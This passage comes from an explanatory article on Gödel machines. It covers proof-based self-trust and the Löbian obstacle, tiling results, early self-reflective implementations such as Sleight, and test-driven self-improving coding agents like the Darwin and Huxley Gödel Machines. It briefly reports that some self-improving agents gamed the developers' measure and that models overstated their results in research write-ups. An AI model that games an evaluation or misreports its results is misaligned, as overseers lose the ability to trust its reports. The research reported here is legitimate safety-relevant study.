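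The strict inequality in the 2011 target theorem would also block this version of the argument, since waiting is never better than pressing. Schmidhuber's relaxed theorem, which uses ≥, would let a self-trusting machine put off the task forever. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not necessarily help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the same paradox in almost the same form.

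### Chains of theories

Two partial solutions give each successor a different theory from its predecessor's. The simpler one, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, starts with ZFC as theory 0. Theory 1 is theory 0 plus the axiom that whatever theory 0 proves is true, theory 2 adds the same axiom about theory 1, and so on. An agent that begins with theory 7 can approve a successor with theory 6, which can approve one with theory 5. After seven rewrites the chain reaches theory 0, and the argument cannot justify another. Designers could start at theory 1,000,000 instead, but the number of rewrites would still be finite.

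Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is trustworthy, but only about statements that something holds for every number ℓ, where a computer can check each case. One such statement is that, for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ. The goal in the button example does not have this form, because it asserts that the button gets pressed at some time, and no finite wait can show that it never will be.

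Fallenstein and Soares apply this chain to expected utility by using bounded, discounted rewards like those in Orseau and Ring's model. This lets them rewrite the comparison as a claim about every cutoff time, by adding the largest reward that could still arrive after the cutoff. The 2011 utility function would need the same kind of rewards for a machine to use this method.

### Tiling results from 2025 onwards

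Recent work has found ways for an agent to accept a copy of itself, but these require strong assumptions or give a weaker guarantee. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) considers a program that decides whether it accepts chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Every program in the chain of successors should keep accepting chocolate. If the program accepts only successors for which it can prove this directly, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting itself.

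Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program can now prove almost trivially that it is good, because it accepts a successor only after finding the required proof. Payor calls the method brittle and says somebody else proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The program still rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a safety proof exists. It has also shown only that proofs will exist, so somebody outside the program must trust the theory before concluding that all its successors will take the chocolate. A Gödel machine could not simply use this method, because its target theorem is about utility, not the existence of proofs.

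In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, rather than proof-based agents. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unchanged.

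Some of the assumptions are severe. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also judge the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their results as sketches.

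The theorem also solves a different problem from Schmidhuber's. It shows that an agent has no reason to change itself, which is valuable if the agent starts with good safety properties. A Gödel machine starts with a poor program and is designed to replace it. It rewrites itself mainly because its computation is slow and limited, whereas the theorem largely assumes that the agent has no such limits.

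*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, lets the agent misjudge its future choices and learn from experience. Its main theorem shows that the agent's estimated gain from modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero. Part of the limitation remains, because the result still needs either a condition on how the agent's choices in different situations relate to each other or a requirement that the agent explore its environment.

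An average error that shrinks to zero is a weaker guarantee than the one Yudkowsky wanted from proofs. An agent that wrongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has an average error that tends to zero, but it keeps making the mistake forever. Any one of those modifications could irreversibly destroy its goals, however well it chose in the other rounds.

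## What has been built, from the 2011 virtual machine to the coding agents of 2025 and 2026?

The 2011 redesign came out of an attempt to build a Gödel machine, which was still unfinished when the paper appeared. In the abstract, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber mention "a virtual machine capable of running the first Gödel Machine implementation". They had therefore built a program that imitates a computer, on which a Gödel machine could run. In the body of the paper, they call the full machine an "ongoing effort". They report no experiments and no self-rewrite that the machine had proved useful, but they conclude that building a Gödel machine is "not as hard as it may seem at first sight".

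### Three ways to self-reflection

The virtual machine was meant to provide self-reflection, a program's ability to inspect and change its own code and running state. A Gödel machine needs this ability to examine and rewrite itself, but most modern programming languages restrict it because people find self-modifying code hard to follow and make mistakes with it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe three ways to get self-reflection.

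They invented a programming language with self-referential constructs, along with a virtual machine to run it. The solver, searcher and scheduler are all programs in this language. An existing solver is therefore awkward to use, because the designers need its source code and have to translate it into the new language.

The second way requires no new language. Scheme programs have the same form as Scheme data, which makes it fairly easy to write a Scheme interpreter in Scheme. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest nesting two such interpreters and running the scheduler inside them. Both interpreters keep their procedures in a shared area of memory that the scheduler can also reach. If the searcher finds a faster way to look up variables, the switchprog can overwrite the interpreter's lookup procedure. But nesting makes the machine much slower. If an interpreter needs 50 instructions to carry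 out one instruction of the program it runs, two nested interpreters need 2,500, and the earlier example machine would have time for only 400 instructions instead of a million.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber ultimately wanted to write the machine in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an assembly program can already read and overwrite itself. The machine could then work with any compiled solver without needing its source code. But somebody would have to write exact hardware axioms for the processor's whole instruction set, which on a desktop processor contains hundreds of instructions.

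### A language small enough to reason about

In 2012 Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a core language that would need far fewer axioms. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, their chapter in Wang and Goertzel's book, lists just 21 basic functions. It also specifies how programs and numbers are stored in memory and how many memory allocations each function makes, so a searcher could work out exactly what resources a piece of code would use.

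In this language the continuation is a list of functions that the machine has yet to run. At each step, the interpreter takes the first function off the list and applies it to the current value. A program can change what it will run next by replacing the list with another one. The first function on the new list then receives the old list as data and can edit it with the same operations it would use on any other list. For example, if the old list contains B, C and D, the function can delete C and put the shortened list back, and the machine then runs B followed by D.

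A program can rewrite its solver, searcher and scheduler, but not the 21 basic functions, even if it discovers a faster way to carry one out. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber point out that self-modification has to end somewhere, since even a program that rewrites its interpreter can't change the processor's instruction set. They kept the functions small and fast to limit the loss from making them fixed. Their C++ version took about 20 nanoseconds per step on an average PC from 2009.

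In the chapter, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explain how to make a program self-reflective, but they present no proof searcher and no proved rewrite. They again describe the implementation as ongoing.

### Sleight

In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, Steunebrink described a system called Sleight that follows the same plan. Sleight translates Scheme programs into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine that lets them read and change the call stack and the value of every variable. Sleight also keeps code in variables, so a program can rewrite its own code as it runs. It can do the same to other programs running alongside it, which suits a machine made up of a solver, a searcher and a scheduler. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

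He also wanted the machine to control when it inspects itself. A machine that can change any of its internals, but only at 2 a.m. each night, lacks this control. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, a program therefore has about 50 million chances per second to stop and inspect a process, which matches the 20-nanosecond steps of the 2012 interpreter.

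Some earlier designs for self-reflective languages were based on an infinite tower of interpreters, in which each interpreter runs the one below it. A program can change how it runs by moving up a level, and there is always another level above. Steunebrink objected that such a system's behaviour would have no foundation, because each level depends on the one above. This matters for a Gödel machine, whose axioms have to specify exactly what every instruction does.

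Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of its saved states. The interpreter goes up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down by saving its present state on the stack and starting a new one. Programs can do what they could in a tower of interpreters, but there is only one interpreter to describe. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". He took the stack from two 1980s languages, Brown and Blond, and added the fine-grained interruptions.

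### What remained unfinished

In Steunebrink's view, the technical problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any time was solved. He was still working on a description of Sleight's instructions that a program running on Sleight could reason with. This description corresponds to the hardware axioms of the 2003 design.

Proof search was further off. Steunebrink said it would be interesting to see how well existing theorem provers could handle code that was running while they reasoned about it, had limited resources, and contained the prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

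He was "not too optimistic" that a Gödel machine, once programmed and started, would become superintelligent on its own. He thought people might have to raise such systems somewhat like children, spending a lot of time with them, occasionally testing them, and correcting them. As a hedge, he was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small initial program.

Later publications describe no completed Gödel machine. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe a different system, Holon, which reasons about how the properties of a whole depend on its parts. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) still calls the original Gödel machine "hypothetical". *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, reviews the history of self-improving programs. It cites his 2003 design, but no finished program that uses proofs to rewrite itself.

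### Testing instead of proof

The new systems named after Gödel are coding agents. Each consists of a large language model and an ordinary program that prompts the model, gives it tools and processes its answers. Gödel Agent, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, was among the first agents to modify this program. These systems adopt a change if it does well in tests, without proving anything about it.

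Sakana AI, a Japanese company, developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia. It starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits a copy of its own Python code, perhaps to add a tool or change the order of its steps. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive, where it can be picked in a later round. Because the edits are programming work, the developers expect an agent that scores better on these tasks to be better at improving itself.

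The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did far worse when the developers switched off self-improvement, and worse without the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents, so a system that kept only the top scorer could have missed that agent.

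The agents found improvements that a human engineer might also have made, such as better tools for editing files, a record of failed attempts, and a routine that generates several solutions and ranks them. An agent developed with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the results of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, agents gamed the developers' measure instead of getting better at the task.

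The archive provides some of the protection against bad rewrites that the proof was meant to provide. Steunebrink had warned that a program that modifies itself directly may be unable to undo the change, so it needs strong justification beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies a copy and keeps the original in case the copy turns out worse. This works for programming tasks in an isolated test environment, where failures do little harm, but not for Schmidhuber's example of a robot at the edge of a cliff, which couldn't restore the previous version after a bad rewrite made it fall.

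### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high test scores, but a good programmer may produce poor successors. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley. Their measure, clade-metaproductivity (CMP), is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

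CMP(a) = E [ max U(a′), over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 4 and 5 of 20. A's estimate is 21/60, or 35 percent. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its children pass 13 and 15, so B's estimate is 36/60, or 60 percent. A system that used only the agents' own scores would choose A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B. It adds some randomness to the choice so that agents with few results can still be chosen.

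It also decides separately whether to create a new agent or continue testing an old one. In the experiments, it created an agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, was at least the number of existing agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. The system can abandon a bad agent after a few failures, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on several tasks straight away.

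Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts, and the system earns no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result doesn't depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
- Proofs use up none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of it.

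Under these assumptions, the choice between parent and child depends only on which would lead to the better final agent, and CMP measures exactly that. But they also remove much of what made the original problem hard, including the agent's single life, the rewards it collected along the way and the computing time it spent searching for proofs.

The theorem also applies only to the true CMP, which depends on the best future member of a clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses an estimate instead, averaging past results over the clade. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that any particular change is an improvement.

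The estimate predicted success better than the alternatives. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score an agent's descendants later achieved. The correlation was 0.44 for the measure used by SICA, another self-improving coding agent, and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Wang and colleagues then gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

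| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it was ahead by only two tasks. It solved 34 of 60 (56.7 percent), while the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 (53.3 percent).

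In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 207 of which were new to it. It solved 40.1 percent of the new tasks, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. The lead over SWE-agent amounts to a single task. The paper's subtitle calls the result "human-level" development of coding agents, but the comparison is with agents that people designed, not with human programmers.

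Replacing the model had a larger effect than all the self-modification. On the full 300 tasks, the rewrites raised the score from 44.0 to 49.0 percent, and switching from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 then raised it to 57.3 percent. The Darwin and Huxley machines can't make that kind of improvement themselves, because they edit only the code around the model. They also can't change the procedure that chooses parents and compares agents, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher.

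Newer models score far higher. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a SWE-bench score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and considers the benchmark effectively saturated.

### Does stronger theorem proving change the picture?

Theorem provers no longer depend on human help in the way that Schmidhuber described in 2009. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the refutation that month in a post on *Computational Complexity*.

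The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. The model found an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is more slowly than any exponential in n.

One might hope a Gödel machine would make this sort of discovery, but the proof alone would not let it adopt the algorithm. The best earlier algorithms with a guaranteed running time needed roughly 1.31^n steps. If one takes Aaronson's formula literally, with natural logarithms and no constant factors, the new algorithm becomes faster only at about a million variables. At that size, both would take far longer than any machine could run. To justify a rewrite, a Gödel machine would have to prove that the new algorithm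 is faster on the problems it will face, and that the gain outweighs the time needed to install it.

Proofs about learned systems face a more basic difficulty. Suppose a coding agent considers generating three solutions and ranking them. Whether this helps depends on how a language model with billions of parameters responds to the extra text, and on which tasks people give the agent. The designers can specify every multiplication in the model exactly, but they have no theory for predicting from those multiplications how many bugs the agent will fix next month. They also have no reliable axioms about its future users.

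Stronger provers could help most with changes like the compiler optimizations discussed earlier, which make a program faster without changing its results. They can't make up for missing premises, and they don't remove the Löbian obstacle if the agent also tries to rewrite its prover.

### AI systems as AI researchers

Researchers rely on experiments for most improvements to learned systems, and AI systems can't yet carry out the whole process well by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. According to AI as Normal Technology's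 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents do make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, and the Darwin and Huxley machines depend on tasks of this kind. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for systems that replace proof with testing because they need tests that can still distinguish a better version from a worse one.
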